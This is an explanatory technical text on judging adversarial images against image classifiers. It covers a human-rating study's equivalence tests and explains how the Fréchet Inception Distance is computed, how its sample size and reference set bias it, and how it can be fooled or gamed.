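Fazlija and colleagues expected newer and more complex attacks to look more convincing. The diffusion attacks mostly did better than the colour attacks, but SemanticAdv, the simplest attack, had a smaller rating gap than DiffAttack and came close to ACA.

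### Reading a p-value of 1.000

For all seven attacks, Fazlija and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that people found the adversarial images more real than the photographs by more than the margin (p-values of at most about 0.0000002). This is little evidence of the attacks' quality, since the photographs got much higher ratings in every experiment.

For the hypothesis that the photographs were ahead by more than the margin, the p-value was 1.000 for the first six attacks and 0.9998 for GA-DMI-FSA. These values mean that if the true gap were exactly 0.2, almost every study of this kind would find a smaller gap than the one observed. They do not mean that there is a 100% probability that people can spot the attack.

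Fazlija and colleagues take the failed equivalence tests as evidence that people rate real images higher by more than the margin. Their conclusion is right, but a failed equivalence test alone does not establish it. The mood study with 15 people per group, for example, also fails an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 points (p = 0.33), but its data are inconclusive.

To show that a gap exceeds the margin, researchers need a test in the opposite direction, which Isager and Fitzgerald call a superiority test and combine with the equivalence test. Its p-value is one minus the p-value of the failed test. They require it to be below 0.025 instead of 0.05 because the combined procedure also checks for a large difference in the other direction. For GA-DMI-FSA, the superiority p-value is 1 − 0.99985 = 0.00015. For the other six attacks, the failed test's p-value rounds to 1.000, so the superiority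 p-value is less than 0.0005. All seven gaps are therefore significantly larger than the margin.

The size of the gaps supports the same conclusion. The published p-values imply that AdvPP's standard error was at most about 0.13, so its gap is about seven standard errors above the margin.

### Convincing attacks and suspicious raters

In the experiments on SemanticAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack, real photographs had average ratings between 0.92 and 1.03. The average was lower in the experiments on ACA (0.72), AdvPP (0.59) and GA-DMI-FSA (0.49), although the photographs came from the same collection. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that participants became less certain about every image when the fakes were harder to spot. This would also explain why participants spent longer on each image in the AdvPP and ACA experiments.

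Each experiment had different participants, so part of the drop could be due to chance. If the result for a new group of 50 has a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.07, the difference between two such groups should have a standard deviation of about 0.09. The drops for AdvPP and GA-DMI-FSA are more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. ACA's drop is about two standard deviations, so chance is harder to rule out.

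The average rating of adversarial images is therefore a poor basis for comparing attacks from different experiments. By that average, SemanticAdv (−1.063) looks slightly better than ACA (−1.155), but ACA has the smaller gap. AdvPP and GA-DMI-FSA have almost identical averages for adversarial images, yet their gaps differ by 0.1 points because participants in the GA-DMI-FSA experiment rated real photographs lower. An obvious attack may instead raise the ratings of real photographs. NCF's colours, for example, are so prominent that an unaltered photograph may look more trustworthy beside them.

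The gap is a better measure, but it also depends on how participants react to the mix of images. If a convincing attack makes people doubt real photographs, the gap shrinks partly because they recognise real images less often. This may help an attacker who wants to spread confusion, but it does not make the adversarial images look better. An evaluator should report both averages, along with the gap and its confidence interval.

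### How far the results apply

All the images had to fool the same hardened ResNet-50, which may have forced larger edits than a standard network would. Fazlija and colleagues checked for this by testing the images on four standard classifiers and comparing each image's average rating with the number of classifiers it fooled. The correlations were close to zero, between −0.16 and 0.08. The researchers conclude that the poor ratings are not specific to the victim model.

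That is weak evidence, because the attacks had still made all the images for the hardened network. Against an easier target, some could have stopped after smaller changes. Testing this would require new images and new ratings, and Fazlija and colleagues estimate that generating ACA's images alone would take about 124 hours on a graphics processor.

The young online sample probably affected the size of the gaps more than the conclusion, since the gap stayed above 0.2 in every age group. Ratings in the AdvPP experiment also varied somewhat with the time of day, but the gap never fell below 0.2.

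Participants also saw only images that had fooled the victim model, which makes comparisons between attacks uneven. NCF's rated images were made from most of the photographs in the collection, while GA-DMI-FSA's were made from only 108. A fairer comparison would use only photographs on which both attacks succeeded, if there were enough of them.

All seven experiments come from the group that designed the protocol, and no other group seems to have replicated them yet. The ratings and analysis code for the six main experiments are public, so other researchers can at least rerun the analysis with a different margin or statistical model.

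## Computing FID on a set of adversarial images

Rating studies take time and money, so many papers on adversarial images report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) instead. Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in 2017 to measure how well GANs imitate real photographs. It applies only to sets of images, and a lower number means the generated set is closer to the real one. It depends on which images go into each set and how many there are, but papers often omit these details.

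### The calculation

The evaluator needs a set of adversarial images and a set of real ones, called the reference set. The calculation then takes four steps:

1. Resize every image to 299 by 299 pixels, the standard input size of the classifier Inception-v3.
2. Run each image through Inception-v3 and save the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it picks a label. These numbers are the image's features, and a network used in this way is a feature extractor.
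3. For each set, calculate the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features, which shows how far the two rise and fall together.
4. Put the means and covariances into the formula

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_r) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_g) - 2\operatorname{tr}\big(\sqrt{\Sigma_r\Sigma_g}\,\big).$$

Here μ_r and μ_g are the lists of 2,048 means for the real and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g are the covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives the exact distance between two sets if the features in each follow a normal distribution, which is only roughly true of real images.

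With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2,$$

where σ is the standard deviation. If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

With more features, the correlations matter as well. Suppose two features each have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.8 among the real images and −0.8 among the generated ones. Each feature matches perfectly when the evaluator checks it alone, but the distance is 1.6.

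An FID of 0 means that the two sets have equal means and covariances. The images can still differ, because FID does not compare each altered image with its original.

### Choosing the reference set

An evaluator can compare the adversarial images with the photographs they came from or with a wider collection, such as the whole ImageNet validation set. If the originals are the reference set, FID measures how far the attack has shifted the distribution of image features, and an attack that changes nothing scores 0. Even untouched originals score above 0 against a wider collection, because FID then measures how closely the images resemble that kind of photograph in general. Images generated from scratch have no originals, so they need a separate collection.

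Papers do not always specify which sets of images they compare. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *DiffAttack*, alter portraits so that face-recognition software matches them to someone else. Their attack is unrelated to the older DiffAttack in the SCOOTER study. Their definition of FID names two collections of face photographs, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but does not specify whether the reference set is each whole collection or only the portraits they attacked. They also write that a lower FID indicates images "distributionally indistinguishable" from authentic faces. This claim is too strong, because a lower FID shows only that the means and covariances are closer.

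Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, give no reference set at all for their ImageNet results. Their attack generates an image with a diffusion model and can copy the most important regions of a given photograph. Other recent papers differ in what they specify:

| Paper | Images per attack | Reference set | All attempts or successes? | FID of clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Tang | 1,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Not reported |
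| Pan and colleagues | 1,000 | Not named in the setup | Not stated | 57.8 |
| Chen and colleagues (query attack) | 1,000 | Statistics from the older DiffAttack paper | Not stated | 57.8 |
| Fazlija and colleagues (SCOOTER) | About 241 to 2,735 | The 2,966 photographs under attack | Evidently successes | 0 by definition |

Pan et al. and Chen et al. both used the ImageNet-Compatible dataset and reported an FID of 57.8 for its 1,000 clean photographs, so they probably used the same reference set. That set cannot be the 1,000 photographs themselves, because their FID would then be 0.

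FID scores from papers with different setups are not comparable. Huang and Tang give the older DiffAttack an FID of 48.6, while Chen and colleagues give it 65.4 and Pan and colleagues between 62.3 and 65.5. The 48.6 is better than the score of the untouched photographs in the other two papers, so combining the results would wrongly suggest that attacking a photograph makes it more realistic.

Even the order of the attacks can change between papers. Huang and Tang report an FID of 51.0 for the pixel-noise attack S²I-FGSM and 70.9 for the recolouring attack NCF, so pixel noise looks much better. Chen and colleagues report 77.2 for S²I-FGSM and 67.6 for NCF, so NCF looks better. The reference set may not be the only reason, since the two teams may also have run the attacks with different settings.

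Resizing can also affect FID. Many attacks produce images of 224 by 224 pixels, which the FID program has to enlarge to 299 by 299. If the program shrinks large reference photographs straight to 299, they keep fine detail that the adversarial images have lost, which creates a difference unrelated to the attack. Programs also use different methods to resize images. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) used clean-FID, a program by Parmar and colleagues that makes this step consistent.

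### All attempts or only successes

An evaluator also has to decide whether to include failed attacks. Many attacks barely change the photograph when they fail, and these near-copies can greatly lower the FID.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of photographs. With a single feature, the originals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A successful attack raises the feature by 1, and a failed one leaves it alone. If the evaluator scores only the successes against the originals, the distance is 1. If all attempts count, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √1.16 ≈ 1.08, so the distance is

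$$0.2^2+(1.08-1)^2\approx 0.05.$$

The score is about 20 times lower, although every image that fools the model is just as distorted as before.

Chen and colleagues' tests of Latent-HSJA show a similar trade-off. The attack starts from a picture of another class and moves it towards the original while trying to keep the wrong label. Raising the number of queries from 360 to 7,200 improved the FID from 67.5 to 60.9, but the victim model's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.2%. The extra queries brought the images closer to the originals, and many were then so close to being classified correctly that saving them as 8-bit files restored the right label.

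Computing FID only on successful adversarial images keeps failures out of the score, but it gives each attack a different set of photographs and a different number of images. If there are too few photographs on which every attack succeeds, the evaluator can report one FID for all attempts and another for successes only.

### Too few images

A small set usually gets a higher FID than a large set from the same source. Two random samples of real photographs from the same collection will have slightly different means and covariances. FID measures the size of these differences, so chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel out.

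With one feature and a very large reference set, a sample of n real photographs has an expected distance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}=\frac{3\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

The first term comes from the error in the mean and the second from the error in the standard deviation. The true distance is 0, but the expected result is above 0 for any finite sample. With 2,048 features, the program estimates about 2.1 million different variances and covariances, so far more errors add up.

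The problem is more serious when a set has fewer images than features. Just as two points always lie on a line and three always lie in a plane, 1,000 images vary in at most 999 directions, even though each image has 2,048 features. The estimated variance in the remaining 1,049 directions is 0, which makes the covariance matrix singular. Real photographs do vary in those directions, so the formula adds a distance that comes from the sample size, not from how the images look.

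An artificial example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose real images have 2,048 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and the evaluator knows the reference statistics exactly. A sample of 50,000 real images would have an average distance of about 21 from the reference, while a sample of 1,000 would average at least 1,235. Real FID scores inflate less because Inception features are correlated and have much smaller variances, but the problem is the same. It is easy to overlook because the formula still returns a number.

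Studies of image generators usually score tens of thousands of images. Lee and Pak used about 30,000 to 70,000 per collection, with one generated image for every real one. Papers on adversarial images often use 1,000, partly because attacks are slow. Chen and colleagues timed the diffusion attack ACA at 115 seconds per image on one graphics processor. At that speed, 50,000 images would take about 67 days. Their own attack took about 10 seconds per image, so 50,000 would take about six days.

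Giving every attack the same number of images removes much, but not necessarily all, of the unfairness. Chong and Forsyth showed in 2020 that the size of the bias also depends on the generator, so one generator can score better than another just because its bias is smaller. They proposed computing FID at several sample sizes n, plotting it against 1/n and extending the line to 1/n = 0, which corresponds to an infinite sample. This works less well when most of the sample sizes are below the number of features, because the points no longer lie on a straight line.

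### Success rate and distance in the SCOOTER study

If an evaluator scores only successful images, a high attack success rate can lower the distance simply because there are more images to score. This may have happened in the SCOOTER results. Fazlija and colleagues used the FID formula but extracted features with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled photographs, so their distances are on a different scale from ordinary FID scores.

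Each attack had 2,966 photographs to work on, so its success rate gives the approximate number of successful images. The six numbers add up to 6,923, and Fazlija and colleagues published 6,924 adversarial images, a difference that rounding explains. The distances therefore appear to cover only successes:

| Attack | Successful images | DINOv2 distance | Images × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2,735 | 147 | 402,000 |
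| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 933,000 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 1,007,000 |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 501,000 |
| SemanticAdv | 422 | 1,329 | 561,000 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 449,000 |

The attack with the most images has the smallest distance, and the two with the fewest images have the largest distances. The rank correlation between the number of images and the distance is −0.83, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed. With only six attacks, a random order would give a correlation of −0.83 or lower about 3% of the time.

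The last column gives a rough check on how much of the distance could come from sample size. If the distances came entirely from small-sample bias, and this bias shrank in proportion to 1/n, all six values in the column would be equal. The products for NCF, cAdv, SemanticAdv and AdvPP are fairly similar, between 402,000 and 561,000, although NCF has eleven times as many images as AdvPP. The products for DiffAttack and ACA are about twice as large, so their images seem to differ from the photographs by more than sample size would explain.

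Fazlija and colleagues also computed a kernel distance, whose usual estimator does not have this bias, and it supports the same conclusion. It is between 0.041 and 0.074 for the four attacks with similar products, but 0.235 for ACA and 0.408 for DiffAttack. SemanticAdv and AdvPP have the worst Fréchet distances but the best kernel distances.

NCF has by far the best (lowest) Fréchet distance, although participants rated its images the least real. Fazlija and colleagues call this result "especially alarming" and take it as evidence that such metrics do not match human judgement. They may be right, but part of the mismatch could come from NCF's 92% success rate. If NCF had fooled the model only 241 times with the same garish colours, its distance would probably have been much larger.

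The evidence is only suggestive, because the attacks change images in different ways and the photographs on which they succeed are not random samples. The 1/n rule also doesn't hold when there are fewer images than features. The version of DINOv2 that researchers usually use for this distance has 1,024 features, more than the number of successful images from cAdv, SemanticAdv or AdvPP.

An evaluator could settle the question by drawing 241 images at random from each attack, computing the distances, repeating this many times and averaging the results. All the distances would be too high, but NCF would no longer have an advantage from its sample size. The evaluator could also compute the distance between the unaltered versions of AdvPP's 241 successful images and the full set of 2,966 photographs. If that distance were also close to 1,865, AdvPP's changes could hardly be the main reason for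 its score. The images are public, so anyone can run these tests.

### Scoring unattacked images first

An FID score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows what the same images would have scored without the attack. That score serves as a floor, since it contains the effects of the reference set, the sample size and the resizing. For the 1,000 photographs that Chen and colleagues used, the floor is 57.8:

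| Attack | FID | Increase over clean photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' attack (up to 720 queries) | 59.6 | 1.8 |
| ACA | 64.8 | 7.0 |
| DiffAttack | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| APA-GC (the strongest transfer attack in the comparison) | 72.0 | 14.2 |
| PI-FGSM (pixel noise) | 94.0 | 36.2 |

The raw FID of Chen and colleagues' attack is about 17% lower than APA-GC's, but its increase over the clean photographs' FID is only about an eighth as large. Subtracting the clean photographs' FID is inexact, because the small-sample bias can change when an attack alters the images, but it gives a better idea of the attack's effect.

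The floor also varies greatly between datasets. Pan and colleagues report 57.8 for their ImageNet photographs, 11.1 for photographs of birds and 11.6 for photographs of cars. When they used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their attack scored 59.8 on the ImageNet photographs and 18.9 on the birds. The attack therefore raised FID by 7.8 points on the birds and by only 2.0 on ImageNet, even though the bird images have a far better raw FID.

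During a diffusion attack, turning a photograph into a noise-like code and back can change it even if the attacker leaves the code alone. Clean photographs are therefore not a sufficient control, and the evaluator should also run the same process without the attack and score the result. For images made from scratch, the matching control is a set from the same generator with the same prompts and settings but no attack. The attack accounts for the difference between this control and the adversarial images, while any remaining gap between the control and real photographs comes from the generator.

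Chen and colleagues varied how far their attack could change the code. As they raised this limit from 0.02 to 0.1, the average accuracy of two victim models fell from 78.9% to 22.4%, while FID rose only from 57.7 to 59.9. They do not report FID for a plain reconstruction without an attack, but the 57.7 for the weak attack at 0.02 is practically the same as the 57.8 for clean photographs, so the reconstruction probably added little to the score.

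The 2.2-point rise in FID is difficult to interpret without human ratings, because the set has 1,000 images and the floor makes up about 97% of the final score. The stronger attack may have barely changed how the images look, or FID may have missed changes that people would notice.

Testing the parts of an attack separately can show which of them raises FID. When Chen and colleagues only steered the diffusion model towards a competing class, the two victim models kept accuracies of 85.2% and 88.8%, and the FID was 59.5. When they only changed the code, the accuracies fell to 20.8% and 24.0%, and the FID was 59.9. The two parts therefore raised FID by similar amounts, although only changing the code fooled the models most of the time.

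Interpreting small differences in FID also requires an estimate of random variation. When Chen and colleagues repeated four versions of their attack with three random seeds, the standard deviation of FID was at most 0.1. This measures variation from randomness in the attack but not from the choice of photographs. To estimate the effect of that choice, an evaluator can repeatedly draw a random subset of, say, 800 photographs, compute FID for two attacks on each subset, and count how often their ranking changes. This test would be useful for Huang and Tang's results, in which their attack scores 44.9 and the closest competitor 45.4.

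### How the spread of the reference set affects FID

Even with enough images and a proper floor, better-looking images do not always get a lower FID. Lee and Pak found that whether FID rises or falls as images improve depends on the reference set. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images from captions, prompts or class names for six collections, and varied the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. More steps generally improved the images according to ImageReward, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

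As the images got better, FID improved when the reference was a collection of faces (FFHQ or CelebA-HQ) but worsened when it was ImageNet or a collection of everyday scenes (COCO or Flickr30K). Results with MJHQ-30K, a collection of images generated by Midjourney, fell in between.

Lee and Pak explain this by how widely the reference images spread out in feature space. They measured the spread in two ways:

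- **Density** depends on the distance from each image to its 80th-nearest neighbour. Their figures imply a typical distance of about 10.6 in CelebA-HQ and 16.4 in Flickr30K.
- **Effective rank** estimates how many directions the features vary in, giving less weight to directions with little variation. It is 1,220 for CelebA-HQ and 1,431 for ImageNet.

Density accounted for about 71% of the variation between collections in how FID responded to additional steps, and effective rank for about 66%. A set of 1,000 images is small relative to these collections, because it can vary in at most 999 directions and all six collections have a higher effective rank than that.

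Lee and Pak compared FID with precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Precision explained 99% of the variation in FID for FFHQ and 69% for ImageNet, while recall explained 67% and 95%. This suggests that FID can get worse on a diverse collection like ImageNet when a generator produces better but less varied pictures.

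They also worked out a simplified case. The real features vary equally in r of D directions, and the generated ones are the same features with a little noise of variance λ² in every direction. The distance is then approximately

$$(D-r)\lambda^2.$$

With 2,048 features, this is 848λ² for r = 1,200 and 648λ² for r = 1,400, so the same noise raises the score less when the reference set is more spread out. More noise always raises the score in this model, so the model cannot explain why FID got worse on ImageNet as the images improved. Lee and Pak leave that question to future work.

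The result was similar when Lee and Pak replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2 or the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance, so a different feature extractor does not remove the problem. The evidence that spread is the cause is weaker, because there are only six collections and the clearest contrast is between faces and everyday scenes, which differ in many other ways. They acknowledge that Stable Diffusion may handle faces and scenes differently. The density figures also depend on collection size, because the 80th-nearest neighbour tends to be closer among FFHQ's 70,000 images than among 30,000.

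Lee and Pak's finding matters for attack papers that use ImageNet, although they did not test adversarial images. An attack that reduces variety, for instance by giving every image a similar plain background, could get a worse FID even if each picture looked more convincing. Lee and Pak recommend using concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ, or reporting density and effective rank alongside FID. An evaluator testing attacks on an ImageNet classifier can't replace the reference photographs with faces, so reporting the two extra figures is the practical option.

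### What to report

A paper that uses FID to compare adversarial images should report:

- the feature extractor and the FID program, including its version
- the size of the generated images, the file format and the resizing method
- the name of the reference set, the number of images in it and whether it includes the attacked photographs
- the number of adversarial images from each attack, and whether they include failures
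- whether all attacks used the same photographs
- the scores of equal-sized random samples, if the attacks produced different numbers of images
- the FID of the clean photographs, and of reconstructions or generated images without the attack
- the variation between random seeds and between subsets of photographs
- the density and effective rank of the reference set, especially if it is as varied as ImageNet

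## When FID misjudges image quality

Even with enough images, a suitable reference set and scores for clean photographs, FID can misjudge adversarial images in particular, because its features come from Inception-v3, an image classifier that an attack can fool. Inception-v3 computes its score for each class as a weighted sum of the 2,048 features plus a constant, so an attack that changes its label must also change the features. FID may then rise even if people can't see any difference in the images.

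The problem should be worst for attacks built on Inception-v3, one of the four surrogates Pan and colleagues used in their tests. An attack built on another network disturbs these features only to the extent that it transfers to Inception-v3.

### Deliberate attacks on FID

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, measured how far someone could push FID on purpose. Write φ(x) for the list of features of photograph x. For every photograph, they looked for the small change δ that moves the features furthest:

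$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x+\delta)\|_2.$$

They took 100 steps per image and then computed FID between the altered photographs and the originals. They also did the reverse. Starting from random pixels, they adjusted each noise image until its features resembled those of a particular photograph. They used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs:

| Images compared with the original photographs | FID on ImageNet | FID on CIFAR-10 |
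|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs with changes of up to 0.005 per pixel value | 3,013 | 142 |
| Photographs with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value | 7,929 | 473 |
| Optimised noise | 1.05 | 9.94 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, a third of the usual limit for pixel attacks. Alfarra and colleagues describe such changes as imperceptible. Redgrave and Czajka's participants, who knew what to look for, usually caught changes of 4/255, so a very alert viewer might notice some of these too. But no viewer would agree with a ranking that puts ImageNet photographs with faint noise thousands of points below images of pure noise.

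Alfarra and colleagues also attacked FID through the random inputs of StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN. This is closer to how Song and colleagues make adversarial images. Under normal settings, the attack raised FID against real faces from 2.65 to 31.7 and left obvious flaws in the generated faces. With truncation, a setting that keeps faces closer to the generator's average, the attack raised FID from 21.3 to 34.1, but the faces still looked good. The attacked faces made without truncation therefore had the better (lower) FID, even though they looked much worse. Truncation makes the faces less varied, which FID is meant to penalise, so this ranking is not entirely an error, but it would mislead anyone who uses FID to measure realism.

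Ordinary attacks affect FID much less. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the pixel-noise attack PI-FGSM raised FID by 36 points rather than thousands. Such attacks are designed to produce a wrong label, not to push Inception-v3's features as far as possible. Their noise is also often visible, so some increase in FID is justified.

To estimate how much of the increase in FID comes from fooling the feature extractor, an evaluator can add random noise of the same size to the same photographs and compare the scores. Random noise looks about as bad as adversarial noise but is much less effective at fooling a network. If the random noise raises FID by 10 points and the attack raises it by 36, most of the attack's increase probably doesn't reflect how the images look. This control works for pixel noise but has no obvious equivalent for recolouring or diffusion attacks.

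### Different images with the same statistics

FID can also fail when nobody has fooled the feature extractor, because it compares only the means and covariances of the image features. Suppose one feature is normally distributed among real images, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while half the generated images have a value of exactly −1 and the other half exactly +1. Both sets have the same mean and standard deviation, so the distance between them is 0, even though the generated images have only two values of the feature.

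Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, give a general recipe for such sets. If the real features have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the recipe places two points along each main direction u_i of Σ, at

$$\mu \pm \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}\;u_i,$$

and gives each point the weight λ_i / (2 tr Σ), where λ_i is the variance in that direction. With 2,048 features, 4,096 distinct points are enough to match the mean and covariance of a million photographs exactly.

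These points need not correspond to any actual picture, but Hao Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, produced the same failure with actual images. Starting from noise, Chen adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their features came close to those of an ImageNet reference set. The results are visibly noise, yet their FID was 24.7, while 512 real photographs outside the reference set scored 58.6. On CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and real photographs scored 76.0. Chen's images had to match only the statistics of the whole set, whereas the noise images of Alfarra and colleagues had to imitate particular photographs.

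The comparison somewhat disadvantages the photographs. With only 512 images, much of their FID of 58.6 comes from small-sample bias, while the noise images were fitted to the same reference sample that scored them, including its random quirks. A second experiment avoids this problem. Hao Chen made artificial features that fall into two clusters but come from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as CIFAR-10 features. With 2,000 items per set, the artificial features scored 24.5 and real ones 24.3. With 25,000, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. More data reduced the bias but did not help FID distinguish the sets.

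An ordinary attack is unlikely to accidentally match the statistics that FID compares. FID is more likely to mislead when developers optimise for it. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators directly on FID and reached a score of 0.72 against ImageNet's training photographs. That is better than the 1.68 scored by ImageNet's own validation photographs, yet people can still easily tell generated images from real ones.

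Training a generator on FID sometimes improves its images, but sometimes it mainly improves the score. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, tested two generators retrained on FID, both of which reached an FID of 0.39. The same distance computed on DINOv2 features improved from 111 to 68 for pMF-H but worsened from 80 to 124 for JiT-H. The retrained JiT-H generates an image in one step instead of 99, which may partly explain why it got worse. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for generators that improve much faster on the features used in training than on others. Researchers who choose an attack's settings by FID risk a mild form of the same problem.

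### Disagreement with human judgement

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) made the largest comparison of FID with human judgement in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They collected 207,000 answers from more than 1,000 paid participants on images from 41 generators trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the FFHQ faces and photographs of bedrooms. Participants saw one image at a time, either generated or from the training photographs, and said whether it was real or fake. Each generator's score was the share of images that people got wrong, so a higher score means more convincing images.

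Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between a generator's FID and how often its images fooled people, except on CIFAR-10. Diffusion models fooled people most often on every collection but the faces, where they were about level with GANs, yet GANs often had the better (lower) FID.

Stein and colleagues measured the variety of generated images separately and found that it did not explain the disagreement between FID and human judgement. Variety might have mattered because FID also rewards it, while people cannot judge it from single images. A generator of convincing but repetitive pictures should therefore do worse on FID than with people. But one GAN, GigaGAN, produced less varied images within each class than most diffusion models and still had a better FID. The researchers also found that participants had not mistaken unusual photographs for fakes.

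None of these images were adversarial, but the result is relevant to attacks because many recent ones use diffusion models. An evaluator who uses FID to compare them with GAN-based attacks may underrate the diffusion images.

### The influence of ImageNet classes

FID misjudges some images partly because it relies on features that Inception-v3 learned in order to tell ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) mapped which parts of a picture affect FID most. Because ImageNet has no class for people, the most influential areas in portraits usually lay outside the face, on objects that do have a class, such as a seat belt or a bow tie.

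They then tested whether they could lower FID just by choosing images with the right mix of classes. They generated pictures with StyleGAN2 and kept a selection in which Inception-v3's top labels were as common as among the real photographs. This alone lowered FID by 8% to 11%. In a stronger test, they generated 250,000 candidates, calculated how often to pick each one to make FID as low as possible, and drew 50,000 images accordingly. The generator itself stayed the same:

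| Collection | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The selected pictures did not look clearly better, although a 60% drop in FID should be obvious to the eye. Visible flaws were about as common in the pictures the procedure favoured as in those it avoided.

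Adversarial images are especially prone to this effect because attacks are designed to add evidence of a wrong class. A targeted attack that pushes every photograph towards "container ship" could make the Inception-v3 features resemble those of a set full of ships, and FID would probably rise even if people saw no ships. An untargeted attack with equally visible noise would spread its errors over many classes and might get a lower FID.

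The effect can also lower an attack's FID, which may be why NatADiff's score improved as Collins and colleagues mixed in more of the wrong class. An attack can also lower FID by making several versions of each image and keeping those that fit the reference set, without making any image more convincing.

### Single bad images and swapped labels

FID describes a whole set, so a single ruined image barely affects it. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in a set of 1,000 images. If one image is replaced by another whose value is 10, far outside the normal range, the mean rises to 0.01 and the standard deviation to about 1.048. The distance from the original set is

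$$0.01^2 + 0.048^2 \approx 0.0024.$$

Shifting all 1,000 images by 0.05 gives almost the same distance, 0.0025. The score therefore cannot distinguish one grotesque picture from a tiny change to every picture, even though the grotesque picture is much more likely to expose the attacker.

FID also does not depend on which label belongs to which image. Suppose an attack turns a husky photograph into an exact copy of a wolf photograph in the same set, and the wolf photograph into a copy of the husky one. Neither image now matches its original label, but the set contains the same pictures as before, so its FID against the originals is 0. An attack could shuffle all 1,000 pictures this way and still get an FID of 0, even though hardly any would match their original labels.

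Computing FID separately for each class would reveal such swaps, but a test set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs has only about one image per class, so evaluators still need people to check the labels.

### Replacing the feature extractor

Alfarra and colleagues propose R-FID, which keeps the FID formula but uses an adversarially trained version of Inception-v3. They trained one version against moderate changes and another against larger ones. When they repeated their attack on ImageNet with changes of up to 0.01, these versions gave scores of 21.0 and 4.5, compared with 7,929 for ordinary FID. Optimised noise images scored 340 with R-FID and 1.05 with ordinary FID. R-FID also rose steadily as they added more blur or random noise to photographs, so it still detects such damage.

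R-FID fixes FID's sensitivity to small pixel changes, but it may not help much with unrestricted attacks. The hardened ResNet-50 in the SCOOTER study had little protection against Natural Color Fool's recolouring, and large colour changes might mislead a hardened Inception-v3 just as easily. Hardening can also make a network insensitive to changes that people see, as it did with one certified digit classifier. And because R-FID still compares only means and covariances, it can miss differences between image sets that match on both.

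Another option is to use a network that wasn't trained to recognise ImageNet's classes. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2 because distances based on its features agreed much better with their participants' judgements. CLIP features are also harder to manipulate by changing the mix of classes, as the table above shows. But neither network has been hardened against attacks, and small pixel changes can shift CLIP's features.

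Changing the features does not solve the problem of matching statistics either. Hao Chen fitted a normal distribution to CIFAR-10 features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Random values drawn from this distribution scored 33.9, while features of real photographs scored 76.5. In *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) add that recognition networks learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness, which people notice. Many of these networks also average their features over the whole picture. Inception-v3 averages over a grid of 64 positions, so a flaw confined to one position contributes only a sixty-fourth of the result.

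Yang and colleagues use several networks at once. For each network, they divide the distance of the generated images G from the training photographs T by that of the validation photographs V:

$$\text{FDr} = \frac{\text{FD}(G,T)}{\text{FD}(V,T)}.$$

An evaluator can compute FID with six different networks, divide each score by the score for real photographs outside the training set, and average the ratios. A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training photographs as other real photographs are. The ratio can vary greatly between networks. In *FeaTok* (Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), the generator RAR-XXL had a ratio of 0.88 with Inception-v3, apparently better than real photographs, but 40.5 with CLIP. Using six networks also helps because an attack is less likely to distort the features of all of them in the same way. At a minimum, an evaluator should include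 a network that played no part in making the images or tuning the attack.

### Replacing the distance

A kernel distance compares images in pairs instead of summarising each set by its mean and covariance. A kernel k gives a number for how similar two lists of features are. If x and x′ are real images and y and y′ are generated ones, the squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

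The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the Inception-v3 features of real and generated images. It is 0 when real and generated images resemble each other, on average, as much as they resemble images from their own set. *M3-Score* (2026) explains that KID removes FID's small-sample bias but uses the same feature extractor.

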